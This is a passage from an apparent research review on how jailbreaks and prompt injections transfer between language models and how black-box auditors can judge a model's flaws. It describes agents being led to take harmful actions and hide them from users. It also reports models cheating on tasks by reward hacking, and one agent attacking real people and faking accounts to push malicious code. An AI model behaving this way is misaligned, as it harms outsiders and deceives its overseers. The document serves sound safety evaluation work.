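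These are correlations, but the researchers also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a large push. Success rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at the best setting, but giving push too much weight lowered it to about 1 percent. Push therefore seems to play some causal role, though the gain was small.

The only evidence on transfer between models comes from one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. A plausible reason is that a suffix must suppress refusal strongly to work on Llama 3.2, and that much suppression is more than enough for Qwen. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes, so almost any suffix might do well on it. Adding random strings of the same length to the requests would show how much of the difference comes from Qwen's general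 fragility.

Push predicted success for suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, much as it had within Qwen. Too few transfers from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded to tell whether push predicted success in that direction. Nobody can calculate push for a closed model, because that requires the model's internal numbers.

### Pictures that work on only one model

Image jailbreaks transfer much less well than text jailbreaks. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised an image to make a model answer harmful requests, then showed the same image to other models.

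A picture optimised to jailbreak one model always worked on that model but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two models shared the component that processes images or were built around the same language model. A picture optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. With image classifiers, by contrast, a perturbation that fools four networks usually fools a fifth.

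The researchers then tried targets that were nearly copies of the source. In one test, the models started from identical weights and differed only in whether their training included some additional data. A judge model's average score for harmful and helpful answers rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent on the targets, compared with about 88 percent on the source. In another test, the target was the source model after further training on the same data. The picture became less effective as the extra training went on. After three passes through the data instead of one, the model scored about 40 percent, not far above the 30 percent it scored without an attack.

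Schaeffer and colleagues found strong transfer only when they optimised an image against eight models that were all very similar to the target. The score on the target then came close to the maximum. Even this failed for one target, which had the same starting weights but was trained in two stages instead of one. The researchers had no mathematical definition of "very similar", so a tester could not have known in advance which models would work as surrogates.

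The results fit the suggestion by Gupta and colleagues that a picture acts like an attack on a model's internal representation. They also show that a failure can disappear quickly during ordinary further training. The researchers searched seriously for transferable pictures and found none, but they do not claim that such pictures are impossible.

### The same recipe with a new seed

Nearly all of these experiments compare models from different families, which differ in seed, data, size and safety training all at once. Few have compared jailbreaks across models that differ only in seed. The main exception is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026).

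Chang and colleagues started from a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters. It covers 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering the text for *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Each recipe has three models, pretrained from different seeds. The researchers gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers per model for each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

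The table compares pairs of models. The first column of figures gives the correlation between the two models in how often each prompt avoids a refusal, corrected for the noise of sampling only 20 answers. The next gives a transfer rate for prompts that work at least nine times in ten on the source model. The last shows how often one type of jailbreak that beats another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model does worse than it on the second.

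| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks also reliable on the other model | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% | 2% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 61% | 25% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% | 27% |

Most of the drop in transfer comes from the new pretraining run, and also changing the data makes little difference. The jailbreak type that worked best on one model was still the best in 67 percent of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27 percent after a new pretraining run. A tester who ranks attacks on one model may therefore be measuring chance effects of a single training run.

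The models have a great deal in common, although the paper's title emphasises their differences. The baseline for the 61 percent is the 75 percent for models from the same run, because even those do not agree perfectly on such a strict threshold. The researchers also took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, and these worked 93 percent as often on a model from another run of the same recipe.

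That 93 percent needs a baseline too. By the automated judge's count, the average prompt avoided a refusal 53 percent of the time, so the best prompts from one run were at most about 1.8 times as effective as the average prompt on another. (The judge missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the 53 percent to 28.)

Separate runs agree largely on which jailbreak templates are strong and which requests are easy, and much less on which particular combinations work. Chang and colleagues examined a group of 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 91 templates with one of 300 requests. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how easy each request was, then subtracted both effects. After the subtraction, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53. This somewhat supports the worry that a high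 AUROC between dissimilar models reflects how well the prompts work in general more than a specific shared flaw.

Differences between data recipes accounted for about half of the variation in the models' average failure rates, though the estimate is uncertain. All 150 models had the same architecture and safety examples, and the recipes probably overlap because developers take most pretraining text from the web. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen with completely separate data.

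The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and order of examples. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out calculations still made the results diverge. The correlation between models from these repeated runs was 0.844, compared with 0.811 for models from different seeds and 0.984 for models that share a run. So two models pretrained separately from the same seed can be nearly as independent in this respect as two from different seeds.

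The gap between shared and separate runs persisted with a different set of safety examples and in models with 150 and 300 million parameters. Nobody knows whether it persists in models hundreds of times larger. Chang and colleagues note that an earlier team pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. A natural next experiment would be to give those ten models the same safety training and test the same jailbreaks on them.

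### A small model as an alarm

Defenders can use transfer too. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose sending each prompt to a very small model before the main one. The small model writes 20 draft answers, and the system blocks the prompt if a classifier flags more than 15 percent of them. The quality of the drafts doesn't matter because users never see them.

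The researchers generated 30,000 attack prompts against three large models, then tried them on six small ones with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. Transfer was uneven, and many attacks produced no unsafe drafts. But harmless prompts almost never produced any, so even a few unsafe drafts suggested that a prompt was an attack.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Suppose an attack makes each draft unsafe with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe draft in 20 is 88 percent, but the chance of at least four, which the 15 percent threshold requires, is only 13 percent. A lower threshold would catch more of these weakly transferring attacks but might also block more harmless prompts.

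Cai and colleagues report that when the small model OPT-125M wrote the drafts, the safeguard missed 32 percent fewer attacks on average than the same classifier checking only the prompt. The reduction was 57 percent for suffix attacks and 8 percent for a second kind written in more natural language. The safeguard also missed 17 percent fewer attacks on average than a check of the main model's finished answer, but the results varied so widely that it must have done worse in some combinations. It caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while checking finished answers took up to 334 seconds. It judged 98 percent of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the classifier on its own, but these prompts were everyday writing and reasoning tasks, which are easier to tell from attacks than innocent questions about dangerous subjects.

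The small model's success as an alarm is not strong evidence that it shares a weakness with the large model. OPT-125M is a text predictor that never learned to refuse, so it may write an unsafe draft in response to a harmful request with or without a jailbreak. The system also treats a refusal by the small model as a warning, even though a refusal means the jailbreak failed to transfer. The safeguard is still just as useful, but its detection rate does not measure how often jailbreaks transfer.

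An attacker who knows about the safeguard could search for a prompt that breaks the large model while the small one keeps writing harmless drafts. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different units. But with image classifiers, a defence that chose at random between two dissimilar networks looked strong until Mahmood and colleagues ran a search against both at once.

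## Attack competitions and shared tests on deployed models

Most laboratory studies of jailbreaks start from small open models, while public contests offer prize money for breaking the models that companies sell. The organisers can then rerun the attacks that worked on one model against all the others.

### A contest to hijack AI agents

Dziemian and colleagues held their contest on the online platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 464 contestants wrote prompt injections against 13 models from nine developers. In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent was doing an ordinary task, such as sorting email, fixing code or working through a website. In most scenarios, the contestant's text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and give no sign of it in its final message to the user. A program checked for the action, and a language model graded the message.

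Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters around their models, so the results apply to the models and not to the products built on them.

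To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on the 13 models and on two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning at length first. (Four of the 15 models cannot process images and received only 2,449 of the attacks.)

### Reading the transfer matrix

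The results form a grid with a row for each source model and a column for each target. A row shows how well the attacks that broke one model work on each of the others. A column shows how one target copes with attacks from every source. Where source and target are the same model, the grid gives the rerun rate. These are some of the entries:

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
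|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Luck alone doesn't explain the successes against Opus 4.5. Contestants beat that model in about one of every 200 attempts, but at least half of the reruns of successful attacks worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, the reruns would also have succeeded only about once in 200. The GPT models and the other Claude models also had rerun rates of 50 percent or more, on a par with much more fragile models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL, so successful attacks on the robust models were rare but no less reliable.

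A transfer rate of 44 percent is also a smaller drop than it looks when compared with the rerun rate. The figures are rough. With 44 attacks, each percentage in the top row could be off by about 15 points either way, and each attack was tried only once on each model.

Dziemian and colleagues counted the attacks found on each model in that model's overall score, which matters most for the robust models. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5 percent of the whole collection, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of those were among the 44 found on Opus 4.5 itself, and without those 44 its failure rate would be at most about 1.7 percent. Another 18 or so were found on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks found on these two Claude models made up well over half of the successes against Opus 4.5 but only 7 percent of the collection.

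Gemini 3 Pro is a cleaner test of transfer because contestants could not adapt their attacks to it. It failed on 16 percent of the attacks, compared with 45 percent for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the asymmetry means

Attacks transferred well from robust models to fragile ones and badly in the other direction, as suffixes did between Llama 3.2 and Qwen in the laboratory. Some of this asymmetry arises simply because more attacks work on fragile models. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 attacks work on a robust model, 200 work on a fragile one, and 8 work on both. The transfer rate from robust to fragile is 8/10, or 80 percent, and from fragile to robust it is 8/200, or 4 percent. The overlap of eight attacks indicates a shared weakness, because independent failures would give an overlap of about two.

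Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit something fundamental in how models follow instructions, while attacks on fragile models often rely on simpler tricks. That may be right, but the matrix would look much the same if attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance. Every attack strong enough to beat Opus 4.5 would then also beat most weaker models, even if the attacks didn't exploit different kinds of flaw.

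The most successful tactics differed somewhat between models. Imitating a model's own reasoning worked comparatively well on all the main groups of models, but some of the tactics that did best on open models were not among the best overall. If only strength mattered, the same tactics should rank highest on every model, so the difference hints that something else matters too. It is only a hint, because contestants chose which tactics to use on which model.

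The choice of scenarios could also produce much of the asymmetry. In the two main rounds, contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If almost any agent is easy to fool in those 13 scenarios, the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 will seem to transfer well partly because the scenarios are easy. Many of the attacks that broke more fragile models come from scenarios in which no one broke Opus 4.5. Comparing attacks only within scenarios where contestants broke both models would remove this effect.

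### Attacks that had already travelled

Contestants could switch between models, and the best way to beat a hard one may be to refine an injection on an easy one first. Suppose someone develops an injection on Qwen3 VL and then finds that it also works on Opus 4.5. The collection lists it as an attack on Opus 4.5, so when the organisers run it on Qwen3 VL, they count its success as transfer even though it was developed on that model.

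Nobody knows how often this happened. The organisers removed exact duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so a text that worked against two models could enter the collection once under each. Successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL, also began to come faster after about 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think contestants may have found a good strategy at that point and reused it. Keeping only the first success of each text and grouping close variants would give a fairer matrix.

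Effort was also uneven across contestants and models. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so the results depend heavily on the habits of a few people. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000, while GPT-5.1 joined only for the last main round. This unevenness affects which attacks ended up in the collection, but it probably did not determine which models looked robust, since most were attacked by between 130 and 160 different people and success rates showed no clear relationship with that number.

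The results for the most widely successful template also need careful interpretation. Dziemian and colleagues converted each successful attack into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, linked attacks with very similar lists, and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest of the five groups was the 63 simulation texts. This group spans nine models and 21 scenarios, which make 189 combinations. Each success counts toward only one combination, so the 63 successes cover at most a third of them. The groups also leave out failed attempts, so they show how widely a template has worked but not its success rate.

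Another group is better evidence that different people can arrive at the same attack, because nine contestants contributed its 19 texts. Each of the other four groups came from a single contestant. The 19 texts begin with harmless material and then turn to an instruction. They succeeded against nine models, but in only three scenarios.

### The contests before and after

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform, with almost 2,000 contestants, 22 models and 44 scenarios. Contestants could attack an agent by talking to it directly or by hiding instructions in material it read. The organisers picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Attacks that had worked on robust models also transferred best in this contest, and fragile models failed on attacks from almost any source.

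Attacks that worked on one model tended to work on others from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The later contest supports this pattern less clearly. Attacks that broke Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model that worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10 percent of the time, but Sonnet 4.5 was also among the hardest models to break, so those attacks may simply have been strong. Attacks that broke Haiku 4.5, a third Claude model, worked on Opus 4.5 at most 10 percent of the time. A better test would take two models that contestants had found equally hard to break, one from the target's developer and one from a competitor, and compare how often the attacks that broke each one work on the target.

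The 2025 collection of attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attack per scenario, the 19 models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios. With ten attacks, most of them broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. Repetition alone could produce about that rise, even if each attack had only a 20 percent chance of working.

The two contests' results support each other, but the contests are not fully independent. Gray Swan ran both, built both collections in a similar way, and may have attracted many of the same people. In 2025, the organisers warned that the success rate against OpenAI's o3 might be inflated because the model was added late, after contestants had practised on the others.

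All the models in these two contests have successors. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its competition with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes a November 2026 round called Hazard Hunt. The table compares Hazard Hunt with the earlier contests.

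| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Injection contest of Dziemian and colleagues | Hazard Hunt, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 | 5.7 million |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

Models may still be improving even though the overall rates are very similar. The contests set different tasks and counted attempts differently, and contestants can spend their time on whichever models are still breakable. In the November round, the rate ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures rank the models but don't show whether the same attacks worked on more than one of them.

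Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests in its standing tests. In a test of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. To the extent that the attacks came from contests against older models, these scores partly measure how often attacks transfer. Low scores may also reflect training against known attacks. After the injection contest, Gray Swan gave the participating developers the attacks that had worked on their own models and on open ones, which they could use for such training. KataGo's developer similarly trained the program against a known attack, and it then beat that attack but lost to a new version of it.

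### Cheating when nobody is attacking

Agents also misbehave on ordinary tasks. *Reward hacking* means getting credit for a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. Gray Swan measures it by giving different models the same 25 scenarios, set in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

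For eight of the 20 models, the table gives the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others come from Gray Swan.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
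| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, so something about a developer's methods probably carries over from one of its models to the next. This has limits, since the rates for Google's models differ by a factor of almost eight.

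These rates don't measure whether two models cheat in the same scenarios. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario. Grok 4.7 would cheat in about 13 of the 25 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 16. Those add up to 29, four more than the number of scenarios, so both would cheat in at least four, and possibly in as many as 13. The transfer rate from Grok to Gemini could therefore be anywhere from 31 to 100 percent.

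Average rates are even less informative about shared failures when models seldom cheat. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, which is close to what a model would have if it cheated every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. They might both cheat every time in the same scenario, each in a different one, or both occasionally in many, so the transfer rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If one model has a rate of 1 percent and another has a rate of 60 percent, all of the first model's failures might still carry over to the second, because the first might cheat only in scenarios where the second also does.

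Separate results for each scenario would settle much of this. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in a well-known set of programming tasks, so that a program could recognise cheating without a human or language model as judge. Efroni published the record of every run, so readers can check which tasks led several models to cheat and whether those models took the same shortcut.

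In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of five models on cybersecurity tasks. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. An automated monitor checked the records and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and with samples of that size, the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance.

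These models cheated in different ways. In some runs they searched the internet for a published solution, and in others they attacked a computer outside the task or probed the test software for the answer. Two models that cheat equally often may therefore have quite different failures. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible to complete normally, and the model kept looking for another way to complete it until it reached internet services outside AISI's systems. If several models cheat on a task like that, the cause may be the task, as with mazes that every agent fails to solve.

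### One model's failure, replayed on others

In a more serious incident, AISI saw the same failure in more than one model. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

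Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, which leaves one in the 79 runs of other models. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so Mythos 5 was more prone to this failure than the other models as a group. But a model from another developer also failed in the same broad way on the same challenge.

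Even Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in most of its runs, so a single clean replay on another model is almost no evidence that the other model is less prone to the failure. A model with the same 21 percent chance of failing per run would get through ten runs without a failure about 10 percent of the time. It would take 13 clean runs to bring that probability below 5 percent.

AISI then built simulated copies of the evaluation and ran Mythos 5 and other models in them. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said they were being tested. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person who had no part in the test did not make it attack less often.

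The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), also covers how the models reasoned. The team found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the team found similar results in models from other developers. This is better evidence of a shared flaw than similar rates would be, because the models went wrong in a similar way in the same situation.

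The lower rates in newer Claude models are harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If a newer model behaves well only because it recognises the simulation, the original failure could still occur in real use. Yet Mythos 5 used the idea that nobody was real to justify attacking, so believing that a scenario is simulated may make one model more careful and another less careful.

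A partial check would be to compare only the runs in which the models never mention a test. If the newer models still attack less in those runs, better training becomes the more likely explanation, although a model can suspect a test without saying so. The newer models also come from the same developer as Mythos 5, and probably share much of its data and training methods, so their better behaviour is weak evidence of whether Mythos 5's failure would recur in a model that another company trained.

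## What an evaluator without the weights can conclude

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether another company's model (the target) would attack outsiders' computers as Mythos 5 did, but can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The evaluator could *replay* a stored set of known failure cases on the target. It could also run a *surrogate search*, looking for new failure cases on a surrogate model and then trying them on the target. In a *direct search*, the evaluator queries the target itself and uses each answer to choose the next input. Each attempt is a hit if the target fails and a miss if it doesn't.

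### Confirming a hit

If an input makes the target fail, the target has that failure, however the evaluator found the input. The surrogate model used to find it may be old, weak or quite unlike the target. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that evidence from queries can be attributed to the audited system with certainty, while other evidence is less conclusive. By that standard, a failure found on a surrogate gives the evaluator something to test on the target, but doesn't establish that the target shares it.

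To confirm a reported failure, an evaluator reruns the case and checks that the judge scored the answer correctly. Many reported failures do not pass these checks. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained small models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as an underestimated risk for one group of patients or a risk factor with its effect reversed, and included eight models without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions.

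It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small jumps in predicted risk. For 15 percent of the checkable reports, the researchers could not find the problem in the model at all.

A confirmed hit also doesn't show whether the target shares the source's flaw or the situation is hard for any model. The cause matters little when deciding whether the target is safe to use on such inputs, but it matters more when predicting whether the source's other failures will carry over.

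### What fifty misses are worth

Let q be the chance, before testing, that the target has a certain flaw, and let p be the chance that a target with the flaw fails on any one case. Assume that a target without the flaw never fails and that the cases are independent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flaw is there after n misses in a row is:

q(1 − p)ⁿ / [q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q]

The transformer Go program lost to the unchanged adversary in 2.5 percent of games. If p equals that rate, an evaluator who starts with even odds that the flaw is present should still give it a 22 percent chance after 50 misses. It takes 117 misses to bring the chance below 5 percent.

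| Chance of the flaw before testing | After 50 misses | After 117 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 22% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 53% | 17% |

Failures in other companies' models can affect the chance of failure an evaluator assumes before running any tests. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test. Someone auditing a similar agent from a fourth company should probably start higher than 10 percent. How much higher is a matter of judgement, because companies choose what to disclose and nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported.

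The Go program also shows how much the result depends on p. After the researchers refitted the adversary, the program lost 78 percent of its games to it. If an evaluator could count on that rate, two misses would lower the chance of the flaw from 50 percent to just under 5 percent. The unchanged attack would need 117 misses to do the same. But refitting requires long training against the target, and an evaluator can't know beforehand that it will succeed.

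For most flaws, nobody knows p, the rate at which a flawed target fails. Suppose the evaluator thinks 2.5 percent and 0.1 percent are equally likely. After 117 misses, the chance that the target has the flaw is 32 percent, instead of the 5 percent it would be if p were known to be 2.5 percent. Getting below 5 percent takes about 2,250 misses. A long run of misses is good evidence against a flaw that often causes failures, but it hardly changes the chance of one that rarely does.

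Correlated cases weaken the evidence further. If the 117 cases are 13 ideas in nine wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the evaluator has really run 13 tests. The chance of the flaw is then 42 percent. When the wordings agree only partly, a formula that Liu and Yang use for repeated audits gives a rough idea of how many independent tests the cases are worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

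Here n is the number of cases, m the number of wordings per idea and ρ the correlation between wordings of the same idea. With nine wordings and a correlation of 0.5, 117 cases count as about 23. (Statisticians use the formula for the uncertainty of an average rate, so it gives only an approximate answer for a run of misses.)

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting assumption, like a legal presumption, determines who has to prove what. If auditors presume that a model is safe, its developer benefits from a small test. If p is 2.5 percent, a flawed model would get through 50 cases without a failure 28 percent of the time, and through five cases 88 percent of the time. If auditors instead presume that the flaw is there, they need 119 cases in a row without a failure to reject that presumption at the usual 5 percent level. A regulator that writes "no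 failures found" into a standard, without saying how many independent cases the auditor must try, has in effect presumed that the model is safe.

### Choosing a surrogate

A surrogate search can reveal a flaw in the target only if the surrogate shares the flaw, the search finds it, and at least one of the resulting cases works on the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these chances are 60, 80 and 30 percent. The search then has a 14 percent chance of revealing a flaw that the target has. If the evaluator initially thought the flaw was 50 percent likely, a search that reveals no flaw in the target lowers that estimate only to 46 percent.

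Trying more cases on the target improves only the last of the three numbers. Even if one case were certain to carry over, the search would reveal the flaw 48 percent of the time, and a clean result would leave a 34 percent chance that the flaw is there. Adding a second surrogate that is equally good and independent of the first would lower that chance to 21 percent. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because models from different companies share many failures and may also lack the same ones. Replaying stored cases has a similar limit, because adding more cases of the kinds already covered won't reveal other kinds of flaw.

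A good surrogate should resemble the target model. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer well between models that represent text similarly, but measuring that similarity requires access to both models' internals. An evaluator without the target's weights has to rely on weaker signs of similarity, such as a shared developer or a known common ancestor.

The evaluator can also build a surrogate from the target's answers. In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra queried each stroke model and then wrote a formula for it, typically with 128 terms. On average, the formulas accounted for 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. They were least accurate for the neural networks, at 94.1 percent. Two models can agree closely on typical inputs without sharing rare failures. For example, the imitator of Llama 2 failed within 100 search steps, while the original withstood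 the search.

The surrogate should also be at least as robust as the target. None of the injections that broke Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so an evaluator who used only Qwen as a surrogate would have wrongly concluded that Claude was safe. But the most robust models are mostly closed, so an evaluator cannot use their weights to compute attacks. And if a surrogate is so robust that the search finds no failures, the evaluator has nothing to try on the target. It may be best to find failures in a robust closed model by querying it, and to use open models for attacks that need gradients.

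A small trial can reveal a poor surrogate early. If the target's developer still offers an older version with well-known failures, the evaluator can check whether the surrogate shares them, and whether new cases found on the surrogate also make the older version fail. If neither is true, it means very little when cases from the surrogate don't make the current version fail.

### Searching the target itself

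A direct search can adapt to the target, so finding no flaws this way is usually stronger evidence that the target has none than a clean result from a replay or a surrogate. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds flaws that exist. Evaluators can measure this rate by planting flaws and counting how many the search finds.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and then trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished by naming ten behaviours it suspected. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

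With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format.

The next table shows the chance that a model has a flaw despite a clean search, based on the two studies' detection rates and assuming even odds of a flaw before the search. For the language models, "clean" means that the evaluator followed up all ten suspicions and confirmed none.

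| Search | Planted flaws found | Chance of a flaw after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke models, queries only | 96% | 4% |
| Language models, ordinary chat | 35.5% | 39% |
| Language models, best tool | 58.0% | 30% |
| The same tool, on the easiest group of language models | 86.6% | 12% |

The stroke models were much easier to audit than a language model is for jailbreaks. They take only 25 inputs, and the groups whose risk they underestimated made up 6 to 13 percent of patients, so a random sample of 50 patients would probably include several from those groups. A jailbreak may depend on one sentence among a practically unlimited number of possible texts.

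The figures for language models also depend on how the model learned the behaviour. Detection was easiest in models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The best tools helped less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when a stronger method was used to train those models not to confess. An evaluator looking for a natural flaw doesn't know which group's behaviours the flaw most resembles, so any single detection rate could be misleading.

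Repeating the same search on a model adds less evidence than independent searches would. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the three audits of each model always agreed, so the 72 audits provided only as much evidence as 24 independent ones. The three unsuccessful audits were therefore all of the same model. An evaluator who treated them as independent and multiplied their 4 percent error rates would have been nearly certain that this model was sound.

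Changing the method can help more. When the agent in AuditBench could also read conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the models, its overall success rate was slightly lower, at 30.9 percent. But it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, and a concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Finding nothing with two methods that miss such different behaviours is stronger evidence than finding nothing twice with the same method.

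A developer could let outside auditors measure their own detection rate without sharing any weights. It could plant flaws in several copies of its model, mix them with the real one, and give the auditors query access to all of them under code names. The share of planted flaws the auditors found would indicate how much to trust a clean result on the real model, though natural flaws may be harder to find. The developer would have to keep the auditors from learning which code name belonged to which model, and someone else would have to check that the planted flaws weren't too obvious.

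### Published tests and new versions

A stored set of failure cases becomes less useful once developers train on it. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's answers to them while the underlying flaw remains. This can happen even when developers sincerely try to fix the problem. KataGo's repairs, for example, stopped each known attack but not the next variation.

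Suppose training on the published cases lowers a flawed model's failure rate on them from 2.5 to 0.1 percent but leaves the flaw otherwise untouched. After 117 attempts without a failure, the chance that the model has the flaw is still 47 percent. The developer can truthfully report a perfect score, but the evaluator learns almost nothing from it about whether the flaw is present.

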